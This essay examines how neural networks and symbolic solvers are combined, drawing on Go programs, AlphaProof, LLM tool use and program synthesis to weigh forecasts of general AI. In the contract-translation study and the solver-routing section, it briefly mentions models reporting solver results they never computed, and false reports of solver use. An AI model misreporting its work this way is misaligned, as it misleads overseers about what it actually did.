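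The critic could want something in between. Chiatti and colleagues treat integration as a matter of degree and place systems on four scales: how explicit the reasoning is, what guarantees the system offers, how easily people and programs can read what passes between the parts, and how far existing knowledge guides the learning. A critic could say that tool use is a start but that general AI needs stronger guarantees or a closer link between reasoning and learning. Chiatti and colleagues give some grounds for this, noting that an LLM with tools can still choose the wrong one or misread the result, and that an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it.

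This intermediate position avoids the choice between "already done" and "not yet invented". The solver exists and the model can call it, but not reliably enough, so the connection still needs work. That could take months or many years, and the position gives no way to tell which. The four scales don't help much here, because Chiatti and colleagues describe them only qualitatively and say that using them in practice will require definitions and measurements. Unless the critic says how reliable the connection must be, and for which tasks, the critic can raise the requirement every time a new system meets it. Chiatti and colleagues also say explicitly that the lack of formal methods doesn't prevent companies from deploying products.

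A few questions would make a critic's position clear enough to support a forecast:

- Is an LLM that writes and runs its own code a hybrid? If not, what does it lack?
- Does the symbolic part have to be present when the system runs, or is it enough to have used one in training?
- May people write the rules and choose the symbols, or must the system do so itself?
- What task would a system with good tools still fail, and would success at it change the critic's mind?

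The critic also has to mean the same kind of hybrid throughout the argument. Suppose a critic argues that general AI needs a hybrid because tools improve LLMs so much, and that hybrids are hard to build because it is hard to build systems that invent their own symbols. Both claims may be true, but they are about different hybrids, so together they don't show that general AI is far off. Opponents make the same mistake when they cite Code Interpreter as proof that the missing component already exists, although the critic was asking for a system that forms its own concepts.

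Marcus mostly avoids the mistake, since he counts Claude Code as a hybrid and expects his other three steps to be what takes a long time.

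## Check how long earlier combinations took

If the add-on argument is right that symbolic components are easy to add, earlier hybrids should have started working soon after both of their parts were ready. Researchers have been building hybrids since at least the 1990s, so this can be checked. Nearly all of that work predates 2025, so it is evidence about how long such work takes but a poor guide to what AI can do now.

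### Go

Neither chess nor Go can be searched exhaustively. Chess programs instead stop after some moves and score the position, for instance by counting pieces. Nobody could write a scoring method that worked for Go. The first Go program dates from 1968, and in the 1990s beginners could still beat the best programs.

The search improved first. In 2006 Rémi Coulom described Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. The program repeatedly follows the most promising branch of the tree built so far, adds a new position at the end, plays a random game from there, and uses the result to update the win counts along the branch. If one move has won seven of its ten random games and another three of ten, most of the next games go to the first move, and a few go to the second in case its early results were unlucky. By 2013 a program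 of this kind could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start, but professionals still won on equal terms.

Neural networks had a longer and less successful history in Go. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reviews attempts from 1994, 1996 and 2008. The 1996 program, NeuroGo, already combined a network with search. It matched GnuGo, a conventional program, on a small 9×9 board but played at a weak amateur level on the full board. The 2008 network predicted 34.6% of experts' moves but still could not play a reasonable game.

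Maddison and colleagues trained a much deeper network, with 12 layers, on positions from 160,000 games. It predicted the expert's move 55% of the time, about as often as a strong amateur. Without any search, it beat GnuGo in 97% of games, while a small three-layer network won only 3.4%. In the same month, December 2014, Clark and Storkey independently reported an eight-layer network that beat GnuGo in 86% of games (*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, 2014). That two groups succeeded at the same time suggests that the deep image-recognition networks and fast graphics processors they needed had only just become available.

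Joining the network to the search was still "far from trivial", according to Maddison and colleagues. The network could evaluate about 850 positions a second, while the search was playing about 47,000 random games a second. They let the search continue while the graphics processor worked through a batch of positions, and added the network's output to the tree when it arrived. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

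AlphaGo added a second network, trained on games the program played against itself, to estimate who was winning. In October 2015, ten months after the two papers on networks, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) note in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had thought this was at least a decade away. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and by the end of 2017 other companies and an open-source project had strong programs built on the same methods.

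### Running code

Python dates from 1991, but a language model gains nothing from an interpreter until it can write working programs. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, could write short ones in 2021. Researchers then found uses for this ability beyond programming. Yang and colleagues describe two methods published in 2023, PAL and Program of Thoughts, in which the LLM writes its reasoning as a Python program and the interpreter does the computation.

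In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI announced on 23 March that ChatGPT would be able to use tools, including some that run computations. One was a code interpreter, which ran Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little harm. OpenAI released it to all paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 7 July, according to Pastis (2023) in Fortune. This was about two years after Codex and less than four months after the announcement.

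Researchers combined LLMs with older symbolic tools at about the same time. Yang and colleagues describe three similar systems from 2023. Logic-LM and LINC translate a question from English into logic and pass it to a solver. LLM+P translates a planning problem into the input language of Fast Downward, a classical planner. The solvers and the planner already existed, but they needed input in their own formats. Several groups connected them to LLMs within a year of LLMs becoming good at translating ordinary language into those formats.

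### Geometry

Researchers have worked since 1959 on programs that prove geometry theorems. A typical deduction engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. It gets stuck when the proof needs a point or line that the problem does not mention. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, so their angles match too.

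AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe, leaves the invention of such points to a language model. The engine first deduces everything it can. If that is not enough, the model proposes a new point, the engine tries again with the extra facts, and the two continue in turn. Trinh and colleagues compared several versions on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students:

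| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Existing deduction engine | 7 |
| Engine with new algebraic reasoning | 14 |
| Improved engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Improved engine, with hints written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry: improved engine, with a specially trained language model | 25 |

These results suggest that building a hybrid takes more than connecting two finished parts. The existing engine was too weak, and the researchers doubled its score by adding the ability to calculate with angles, ratios and distances. Adding a general LLM then helped it solve only one more problem, while adding the specially trained model helped it solve eleven more.

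The researchers trained that model on proofs made with the engine. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, had the engine deduce what followed, and worked backwards from each conclusion to find which facts and points it needed. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9% of which used an extra point. They trained the model on all of them and then again on that 9%.

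It is hard to say when the neural part of AlphaGeometry became good enough. The model is a transformer, a design from 2017, and it learned only from synthetic proofs. Much of the delay after 2017 was probably because no one yet had both the idea and the computing power to generate them.

### Formal proof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works with Lean, a language and proof checker that dates from 2013. Language models had been producing proofs for checkers to verify since about 2020, with modest results. The best earlier system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, list from before mid-2024 solved 43.4% of a set of school competition problems. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version of the set with two minutes of computing per problem. It learned in five stages:

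1. A network with three billion parameters learns to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. It then studies some 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people have written in Lean.
3. A version of Google's LLM Gemini translates about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements, since one problem can have many translations.
4. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. The network proposes steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, a tree search decides which steps to explore, and Lean carries them out and rejects any that are invalid.
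5. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, which makes it a better guide for the next round of attempts.

A bad translation does no harm at stage 3, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a statement that no longer matches the original problem. The main training loop took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's processors running for 20 days. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generates variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and repeats the loop on those before returning to the original.

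In July 2024 DeepMind tried the system on that year's Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking two to three days for each, including one that only five human contestants had solved. A new version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

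People had translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation that is harmless in training would invalidate the answer in the contest. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, welcomed both systems as hybrids but called this translation "a kind of cheat on the input". His objection was fair at the time, but a year later, in July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini Deep Think, an LLM that reasons at length, had reached the gold-medal standard working directly from the problems in English.

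AlphaProof, a hybrid, was the first to reach medal level at this contest, with a silver, but that later success shows that the formal part wasn't necessary. Gemini wrote its proofs in English too, without using a proof checker for its answers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train another LLM, Nemotron, for the same contest with other LLMs judging its proofs.

### Hybrids that disappointed

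Several researchers in the 1990s tried to build logical rules into neural networks. In one method, from Jude Shavlik's group, each rule became a unit in the network. For the rule "A is true if B and C are true", the unit for A might receive a weight of 4 from B and 4 from C and become active only above a total of 6, so both conditions must be true. The network starts out following the rules, and training on examples can then correct them.

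The method worked only for a limited part of logic. Standard networks of the time could express facts about particular cases but had no good way to represent statements about "every" or "some". Marcus, who wanted these hybrids to succeed, concedes that their results were not compelling. He suspects that the networks were too weak on the hardware of the day, and also blames neural network researchers for dismissing anything symbolic.

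Powerful networks arrived about 20 years later, with the image-recognition systems of 2012, but they did not make the 1990s designs successful. The hybrids that spread were looser combinations, in which a network guides a search or calls a tool. Joint training of networks and rules, the closest successor to the early work, is still mainly a research topic. So the early hybrids probably needed more than better networks.

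AutoGPT's period of failure was shorter. The program, released in March 2023, gave GPT-4 a goal and had it list the tasks involved, carry one out with a tool such as web search, read the result and choose the next task. Many people expected effective agents within months. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes the results a year later as "underwhelming" and suggests that the models were bad at planning and at handling unfamiliar situations.

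The post also reports a simpler explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who say the models made too many small mistakes. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 15 steps correctly only 46% of the time. At 99.5% per step, the figure rises to 93%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually works.

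Coding agents were the first to work well. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, nearly two years after AutoGPT. Code suited agents because a compiler or test reveals many mistakes immediately, and the agent can try again. Agents for general office work took longer to mature. According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT Work, which can use a user's apps and files to produce finished documents, began reaching paying customers on 9 July 2026. Less capable general agents had come earlier.

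AutoGPT mainly needed a better model. It already had the basic symbolic parts, and the loop around the model has changed much less than the model itself. Even a minimal harness such as Mini-SWE-Agent now gets good results. Developers have also improved the tools and memory handling since 2023, so better models don't explain all of the progress.

### What the dates show

In the table below, "history" marks results from before 2025. The last column counts time from the first serious attempt to combine the parts, because counting from when both parts were good enough would leave out the failures.

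| Combination | Symbolic part existed | Network good enough | Working hybrid | Wide use | First attempt to working hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: network and tree search (history) | 1950s; Monte Carlo version 2006 | December 2014 | October 2015 | 2017 | 19 years, from NeuroGo |
| LLM and code interpreter (history) | 1991 | 2021 | By early 2023 | July 2023 | About 2 years |
| Geometry: language model and deduction engine (history) | 1959; rule engine 2000 | 2017 at the earliest | January 2024 | Research only | Unclear |
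| Language model and proof checker (history) | 1967; Lean 2013 | No separate date, since Lean helped train it | July 2024 | Not AlphaProof itself by late 2025 | About 4 years |
| LLM agents with software tools | 1970s | About 2025 | 2025 | 2025–26 | About 2 years, from AutoGPT |
| Logical rules built into networks (1990s designs: history) | 1950s | Not in the 1990s | Small research systems | None | Over 30 years so far |

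The symbolic part often does seem to have been ready before the neural part was good enough, but the pattern is less clear than the table makes it look. If the only evidence that a network was good enough is that the hybrid worked, the argument is circular, because the network will always appear to have been the missing piece. The Go result avoids this problem because Maddison and colleagues tested their network without any search. The geometry result partly avoids it because Trinh and colleagues kept the engine the same and changed only what proposed the points.

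Python and the command line had been ready for years, but some other symbolic parts needed more work. Tree search was no use for Go until Coulom's version, and the geometry engine needed new algebra.

Even so, the record supports an important part of the add-on argument. Once a network was good enough, engineers combined it with the symbolic part in ten months for Go and about two years for code, and products followed quickly. In Go, most of the wait was for a good network, which a program without search would also have needed, so needing search added ten months at most.

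The same record is evidence against assuming that an old component will be quick to add. In 1996 tree search was about 40 years old, and NeuroGo had already combined it with a neural network. Anyone who concluded that a strong hybrid was close would have been wrong by almost two decades. In early 2015 the same reasoning would have been right, and the experts who expected another decade were wrong. A forecaster couldn't have told these situations apart by the age of tree search, but could have seen that the network had changed by testing it on its own.

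A forecaster of general AI should ask which neural ability a hybrid still needs and how fast that ability is improving. These questions are easier to answer when someone has already built a weak version of the hybrid, as with AutoGPT in 2023, than when nobody can say what the network would have to do.

### Which cases get remembered

The successes in the table are there because they are famous. Nobody has counted all the attempts to build hybrids, and laboratories rarely publish the ones they abandon, so the success rate is unknown but must be lower than it appears from these cases.

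The famous cases also all have automatic checks. The rules of Go determine who has won, code runs or crashes, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. A system can therefore practise millions of times without a person marking its work. Most jobs have no such check. A manager may not learn for years whether a decision was right, and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

An automatic checker doesn't guarantee success either. With Lean checking every proof, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. About a quarter of Olympiad geometry problems could not be written in AlphaGeometry's language.

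Hybrids also exist outside such tidy domains. By 2020, Google Search combined the Knowledge Graph, a symbolic database of facts, with BERT, a language network that Google had added to Search about a year after introducing it. This hybrid reached far more people than AlphaGo, but outsiders could not tell how much each part contributed, so it is weak evidence about what symbols add.

Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, fits the pattern worst. The project began in 1984, and by 2023 LLMs were fluent enough to translate for it. That year its founder, Doug Lenat, and Marcus proposed several ways to join the two, such as having Cyc check an LLM's answers. Three years later, no such combination is in wide use. Translating everyday English into Cyc's formal language may still be too unreliable, or LLMs may have learned enough common sense from text that few developers see a need for Cyc.

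## Judge how hard it is to connect the parts

Cyc and LLMs have coexisted for years, but no one has combined them to much effect. Critics could say that symbolic methods in general have the same problem, since the parts are old but connecting them is hard. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that most closely coupled hybrids are fixed workflows for a single task, and that a pattern that would work for all tasks seems difficult to describe. It is also unclear which knowledge belongs in which part. A network suits judging whether two words are near-synonyms, which is a matter of degree, while rules suit checking the syntax of code, because a line that is almost grammatical is still wrong.

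Some of the difficulty comes from the available tools. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) compare the tools for building such systems and find few shared libraries and a steep learning curve. For example, two rival tools, DeepProbLog and Scallop, require users to know different logic languages. A well-funded laboratory could fix these problems. Marra and colleagues identify two challenges that money would less obviously solve. Symbols must mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts, and reasoning with them can take too much computation.

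### Right answers with the wrong meanings

Suppose designers train a network on dashcam images and supply only the correct decision for each, stop or go. The network has to work out whether the image contains a pedestrian or a red light, and a fixed rule then says to stop if it contains either. Nobody labels the pedestrians or the lights. The network could learn to output "red light" for both, and the car would still stop whenever it should. The mistake shows up only when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must stop for people:

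| In the road | Network's output | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, and may hit the pedestrian |

This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a hybrid gets the right answers by attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the rule is correct and the training data contain no errors. More data would not help the car, because the rule treats lights and pedestrians alike. Even a training set with every combination of the two would fit both meanings.

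In other tasks more data does help. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding examples such as 4 + 4 = 8 would rule this out, since only one value for the 4 fits. But this works only if the task supplies the total. Marra and colleagues describe a version with three images, in which the network learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

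Shortcuts are common in the field's benchmarks, but Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to know how common they are in real applications. They do no harm if the only aim is a correct decision on the original task, but they matter more for general AI, which would have to apply what it learned in one setting to many others.

The most reliable remedy is for people to label some of the pedestrians and lights, but this is expensive and gives up part of the appeal of learning through rules. One way to reduce the labelling is to train five to ten networks that solve the task in different ways and compare their outputs. These will match for green lights, which the rule treats differently, but differ for pedestrians and red lights, so people can focus on labelling those. Remedies that need no labels are less expensive but prevent only some shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues consider finding an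 inexpensive and effective remedy an open problem. The problem gets worse if the system also has to learn the rule, because then even correct labels for the concepts may not lead it to the right rule.

Large pretrained models should be less prone to this, at least for everyday concepts, because a model trained on millions of captioned images has already had to distinguish people from traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues think this is plausible, but they cite 2025 studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, or wrote programs whose symbols didn't mean what their names suggested.

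### The cost of reasoning about uncertain symbols

A network usually outputs a probability for each possible digit rather than a single digit, so the symbolic part has to consider every combination. Suppose two handwritten digits add up to 8. The network gives the first digit a 0.6 probability of being 1 and 0.4 of being 7, and the second a 0.3 probability of being 1 and 0.7 of being 7. Two readings fit, 1 + 7 and 7 + 1, so the probability of a total of 8 is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. As in the earlier example about coffee and publications, training raises this probability towards 1, in this case by making the network more confident that the first digit is 1 and the second is 7.

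This calculation is called weighted model counting. A "model" here is a complete set of values that satisfies the rules. Its weight is the product of the probabilities of those values, and the count is the sum of the weights.

The difficulty is that the number of joint readings multiplies by ten with each uncertain digit. Two single digits have 10 × 10 = 100 joint readings. Two four-digit numbers have eight uncertain digits, so they have 10^8, or 100 million, and two eight-digit numbers have 10^16.

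The structure of addition avoids most of this work. Each column passes only a carry of 0 or 1 to the next, so a program can handle the columns one at a time. The right-hand column has 100 possible pairs of digits, and each of the other three has 200 cases because each pair can come with either carry. That makes 700 cases instead of 100 million. But a general-purpose system has to find such a structure itself, and many problems have none as convenient. DeepProbLog looks for one by compiling the rules into a compact circuit, but in the worst case the circuit also grows exponentially.

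Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard. Problems in the class #P involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as determining whether any exist. A fast method for every case of a #P-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

This result concerns exact answers in the worst case, so it doesn't show that typical cases are slow or that estimates are useless. A purely neural system that had to produce the same exact probabilities would face the same problem. Many hybrids never need to count. If an LLM uses a solver to make a timetable, the solver only has to find one valid timetable, and Marra and colleagues note that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. They describe the claim that neurosymbolic AI cannot scale as one of the field's misconceptions.

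### Training a network around a black box

LeCun's objection was that backpropagation cannot pass through rules whose output jumps. One way round it is the method that Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, describe, which needs only yes-or-no verdicts from the symbolic part. Take images of the numbers 28 and 35, with only the total, 63, given:

1. The network outputs ten probabilities for each of the four digits.
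2. DPNL fills in some of the digits and asks an ordinary addition program whether the total will be 63. The program can answer yes, no or "not enough information".
3. If the last digits are 8 and 4, the total ends in 2, so the answer is no. That eliminates all 100 readings of the other two digits at once. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 90 fail in this way.
4. If the last digits are 8 and 5, the program cannot tell yet, so DPNL fills in another digit and asks again.
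5. DPNL keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the total is 63. They start at 0 and 1. Each yes raises the lower limit by the probability of the readings it covers, and each no reduces the upper limit in the same way. The search can stop whenever the limits are close enough.
6. The result is a sum of products of the network's own probabilities. Backpropagation can therefore calculate how each one affects it and adjust the network, without ever passing through the addition program.

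The symbolic part could equally be a logic solver. Valentin and colleagues measured the reasoning time per training example, and the accuracy on new sums when the search stopped early:

| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog, exact | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early | Accuracy when stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 s | 0.03 s | 0.006 s | 91% |
| 3 | Timed out | 0.48 s | 0.03 s | 86% |
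| 4 | Timed out | 6.1 s | 0.27 s | 83% |
| 8 | Timed out | Timed out | 1.9 s | 72% |

Stopping early barely reduced accuracy up to four digits, but at eight digits the results varied widely from run to run. A rival method, A-NeSI, trains a second network to approximate the symbolic reasoning. It reached 70% accuracy at eight digits in as little as a hundredth of a second per example, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on the error.

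Approximation can also fail abruptly. In a test on 4×4 Sudoku grids of handwritten digits, the system did no better than chance at telling valid grids from invalid ones with 0.05 seconds of reasoning per grid, but reached 88% accuracy with 0.08 seconds. On full 9×9 grids, which have 10^81 possible readings, exact reasoning timed out, and stopping early gave 76% accuracy.

Abductive learning is simpler still, because it doesn't need the probability of the total. If the network reads the two numbers as 28 and 36, a solver looks for the nearest readings that add up to 63, and the network trains on those as if they were labels. But 27 + 36 is as near as 28 + 35, so the network may learn the wrong digit.

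These methods make training practical on problems that earlier systems couldn't handle. But the problems are still small, and in each one a person chose the symbols and wrote the rules.

### Connecting the parts through text

An LLM can avoid both the differentiation problem and the sum over readings by settling on one interpretation of the problem and writing it out as code or logic. The solver then works only on that interpretation. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives the example of counting the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and boxes of six. The LLM writes a short program stating that x and y are non-negative whole numbers and that 4x + 6y = 50. A sandbox runs the program, and the solver finds four solutions: (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1). The output returns to the LLM as text. If the program had crashed, the LLM would have received the error message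 and could have tried again.

This also weakens Yang's point about fixed workflows, because the LLM writes a new program for each problem. The developers only have to build the sandbox and the message channel.

Sun and Meel go further and train the LLM for the job. They first train it on 1,260 problems with working solver programs, then on 1,575 yes-or-no logic puzzles, where each attempt is scored. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1, so random guessing scores worse on average than "I don't know". The LLM also gets small bonuses for a readable answer and a program that runs, and another full point if its formula is logically equivalent to the one behind the puzzle. The solver Z3 checks this by searching for any case in which one formula is true and the other false.

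Sun and Meel report that this training substantially improved reasoning with solvers, even on kinds of puzzle the LLM had not practised. Rewarding the formula matters because an LLM can easily get a yes-or-no puzzle right by accident with a wrong formula, which is a reasoning shortcut in text form. The remedy works only because the puzzles came from known formulas, and nobody has the true formula for a contract or a medical history.

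### Mistranslation

The solver's answer is only as good as the translation. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates programs that don't run from programs that run but describe the wrong problem. The second kind returns an answer with no error message to reveal the mistake. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), letting models revise their work over several rounds meant that more of it compiled, but no more of it was correct. Every model's pass rate was below 10%. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so current ones may do better.

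Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested translation on real legal language. They gave five LLMs clauses from non-disclosure agreements and asked whether a statement follows from the clause, contradicts it or does neither. Each LLM answered in three ways: directly, by translating the text into logic for Z3 to evaluate, and by translating the text and then judging the logical version itself. Always choosing the most common label would score 48%.

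| LLM | Alone | With Z3 | Judging its own translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 58.6% |

The solver helped only Claude and made the other four models do worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that translation is the main bottleneck. The last column is also less reassuring than it looks, because the models often gave an answer without working through the logic, although the prompt told them to give the result of running the solver. Their answers could differ from what Z3 would have returned, so even the correct ones were unproven.

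The translations often failed because contracts leave many assumptions unstated. One clause requires the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states why the information was disclosed. Many readers would infer that limit anyway, but Z3 can derive it only if the translation includes the missing premise. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 89 labels changed from "follows from the clause" or "contradicts the clause" to neither. Even their annotators agreed only 81% of the time.

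An earlier study, *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025), found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On puzzles about who lives in which house, writing code for a solver raised the model's score from 28% to 72%. On questions about what follows from a set of everyday facts, translating them into logic reduced its score from 82% to 27%, largely because the translations omitted things people take for granted, like the fact that a puppy is a dog. Current models need less help with such puzzles, so the size of the gain is out of date. But it still seems right that solvers help when the rules are explicit and the search is long, and hurt when most of the rules are unstated.

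### Choosing a tool and waiting for it

An LLM must therefore judge when to use a solver and which one to use. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) paired an LLM with two kinds of solver on problems where new information can overturn a conclusion. For instance, "birds fly" supports the conclusion that Tweety flies until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The LLM scored 92.9% with a solver designed for such exceptions, but only 35.8%, barely above chance, with a solver for ordinary logic, in which new information never overturns a conclusion. The ordinary-logic solver did better on constraint puzzles.

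Several groups have built routers to make this choice. *SymbolLKG* (2026), for example, sends problems with many numerical constraints to Z3 and those that need a formal proof to the theorem prover Prover9. Sun and Meel instead assign one of five solvers at random to each training problem, so that the LLM learns to use them all. False reports of solver use in a model's output are also easy to catch, since the harness records every call.

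Ordinary software engineering can mostly handle slow calls. *AutoVSR* (2026), a system for analysing circuit diagrams, runs each solver in a separate process with a time limit, so a difficult calculation cannot freeze everything else. Sun and Meel run many solver calls in parallel on a separate server. When a calculation times out, the LLM still has to simplify the problem, try another method or give up.

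Solvers can also save time. *ReaComp* (2026) describes a system that uses an LLM once to write a reusable solver for a family of problems. On a hard set of puzzles, the best of these solvers got 74.7% right with no further use of the LLM, while sampling the LLM repeatedly for each puzzle got 68.4% right and cost $57.83.

### Months of engineering or open research

A large laboratory could probably add time limits, parallel calls, routing and checks that a solver really ran within months. Most of the necessary techniques are already in the systems above, many of which came from small academic groups. Training an LLM to translate problems would probably take a similar amount of time, provided that someone can generate problems with known formulas. Two people at one university produced SAT-RL.

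The difficulty of translation is harder to judge when there is no known formula. No general method can tell whether a program that runs describes the problem its user had in mind. But this may not delay general AI much, because a purely neural AI would also have to work out the unstated assumptions in a contract. Needing a solver only adds the work of writing those assumptions down. The results from Claude suggest that this gets easier as LLMs improve, though one model out of five is weak evidence.

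Reasoning shortcuts are still an unsolved problem. After several years of research, the reliable remedies still require people to label the concepts, and nobody could label everything a general AI would have to recognise. Researchers probably won't find a general way to reason exactly over large sets of uncertain symbols, so progress there depends on finding approximations good enough for each task.

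These two problems mainly affect hybrids that train a network through rules. An LLM that writes programs for a solver largely avoids them, because it takes the meanings of its symbols from ordinary language and gives the solver one interpretation at a time. The claim that integration will take a long time is therefore much better supported for hybrids trained through rules than for LLMs that use a solver as a tool.

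## Ask where the symbols and rules will come from

A solver needs symbols and rules to work with. The wording of a logic puzzle supplies them, but in most situations a system has to work out for itself what to keep track of and how those things behave. This gives critics their best reply to the add-on argument. Symbol manipulation is old, but nobody has found a general way for a system to learn which symbols and rules to use.

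Marcus conceded in 2020 that operations over variables do not explain learning. A machine can use them to apply a rule such as y = x + 2, but they don't explain how it could find the rule in a table of measurements or determine that x and y were worth measuring. Marcus therefore asked for systems that acquire abstract knowledge as well as manipulate it. Such systems would need learned abstractions, which are reusable concepts or rules formed from experience rather than supplied by a designer.

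### Writing the knowledge by hand

Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, is the best-known attempt to manage without such learning. An example from Marcus shows why writing rules by hand never seems to end. The rule "If a bottle of liquid breaks, the liquid escapes" fails if the liquid has frozen or the bottle is in a sealed bag. Each exception brings in further concepts, such as freezing and sealing, which need rules and exceptions of their own.

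Yang thinks experts can build the symbolic part by hand for a narrow, closed field such as theorem proving. For a system as broad as an LLM, Yang calls the task intractable and points to Cyc, which has paused in recent years. Cyc doesn't prove that the task is impossible, but it remains unfinished after decades, so there is little reason to expect a quick result from the same approach. Yang would rather use data to align, merge and extend the many symbolic systems that already exist in separate fields. That might avoid writing many of the rules by hand, but it still requires research.

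### The cost of searching for rules

Program synthesis searches for a program instead of having a person write it. It is usually tested on the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles share a rule. Programmers therefore cannot write the rules in advance, and each puzzle has too few examples for ordinary neural training. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

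A program for such a puzzle might find the largest shape, cut it out, mirror it and colour it red. Suppose a system has 50 building blocks of this kind and the right program is eight blocks long. With 50 choices at each step, there are 50^8, or about 3.9 × 10^13, programs to try. Now suppose the system has learned ten abstractions, each of which replaces several blocks, and that these shorten the program to four steps. The system now has 60 blocks to choose from, but only 60^4, or about 1.3 × 10^7, programs to try.

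| Blocks | Length of program | Possible programs | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 15 months |
| 50 | 12 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 7.7 million years |
| 60, with useful abstractions | 4 | 1.3 × 10^7 | 13 seconds |
| 60, with useless abstractions | 8 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 5 years |

The last row shows why the choice of abstractions matters. Ten blocks that don't shorten the program make the search about four times longer.

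A neural network can also help by narrowing the choice at each step. If it picks out five plausible blocks each time, an eight-step program leaves 5^8, or 390,625, possibilities, which take less than half a second to check. But if the five ever leave out the right block, the search won't find the program. These counts are simplified, since many sequences of blocks make no sense and some blocks need further settings, such as a colour. Still, faster computers alone won't solve the problem, because without narrowing, each extra step multiplies the work by 50.

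### How DreamCoder learned its own building blocks

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, tried to learn the abstractions as well as the programs. It is now history, but it is still the clearest example of the idea. It repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of problems, while a neural network suggests which blocks to try.
2. It compares the successful programs, looks for pieces they have in common and adds the most useful ones to its library as new blocks.
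3. It runs random programs from the enlarged library to create practice problems with known solutions. The network trains on these and on the problems that DreamCoder has already solved, and so makes better suggestions in the next round.

DreamCoder adds code to its library based on how much space that would save. Suppose the same five-block sequence appears in 20 solutions, taking up 100 blocks. Storing it in the library would reduce that to 25 blocks, five for the definition and one for each use. A sequence that appears only once isn't worth storing, because it would take up six blocks instead of five.

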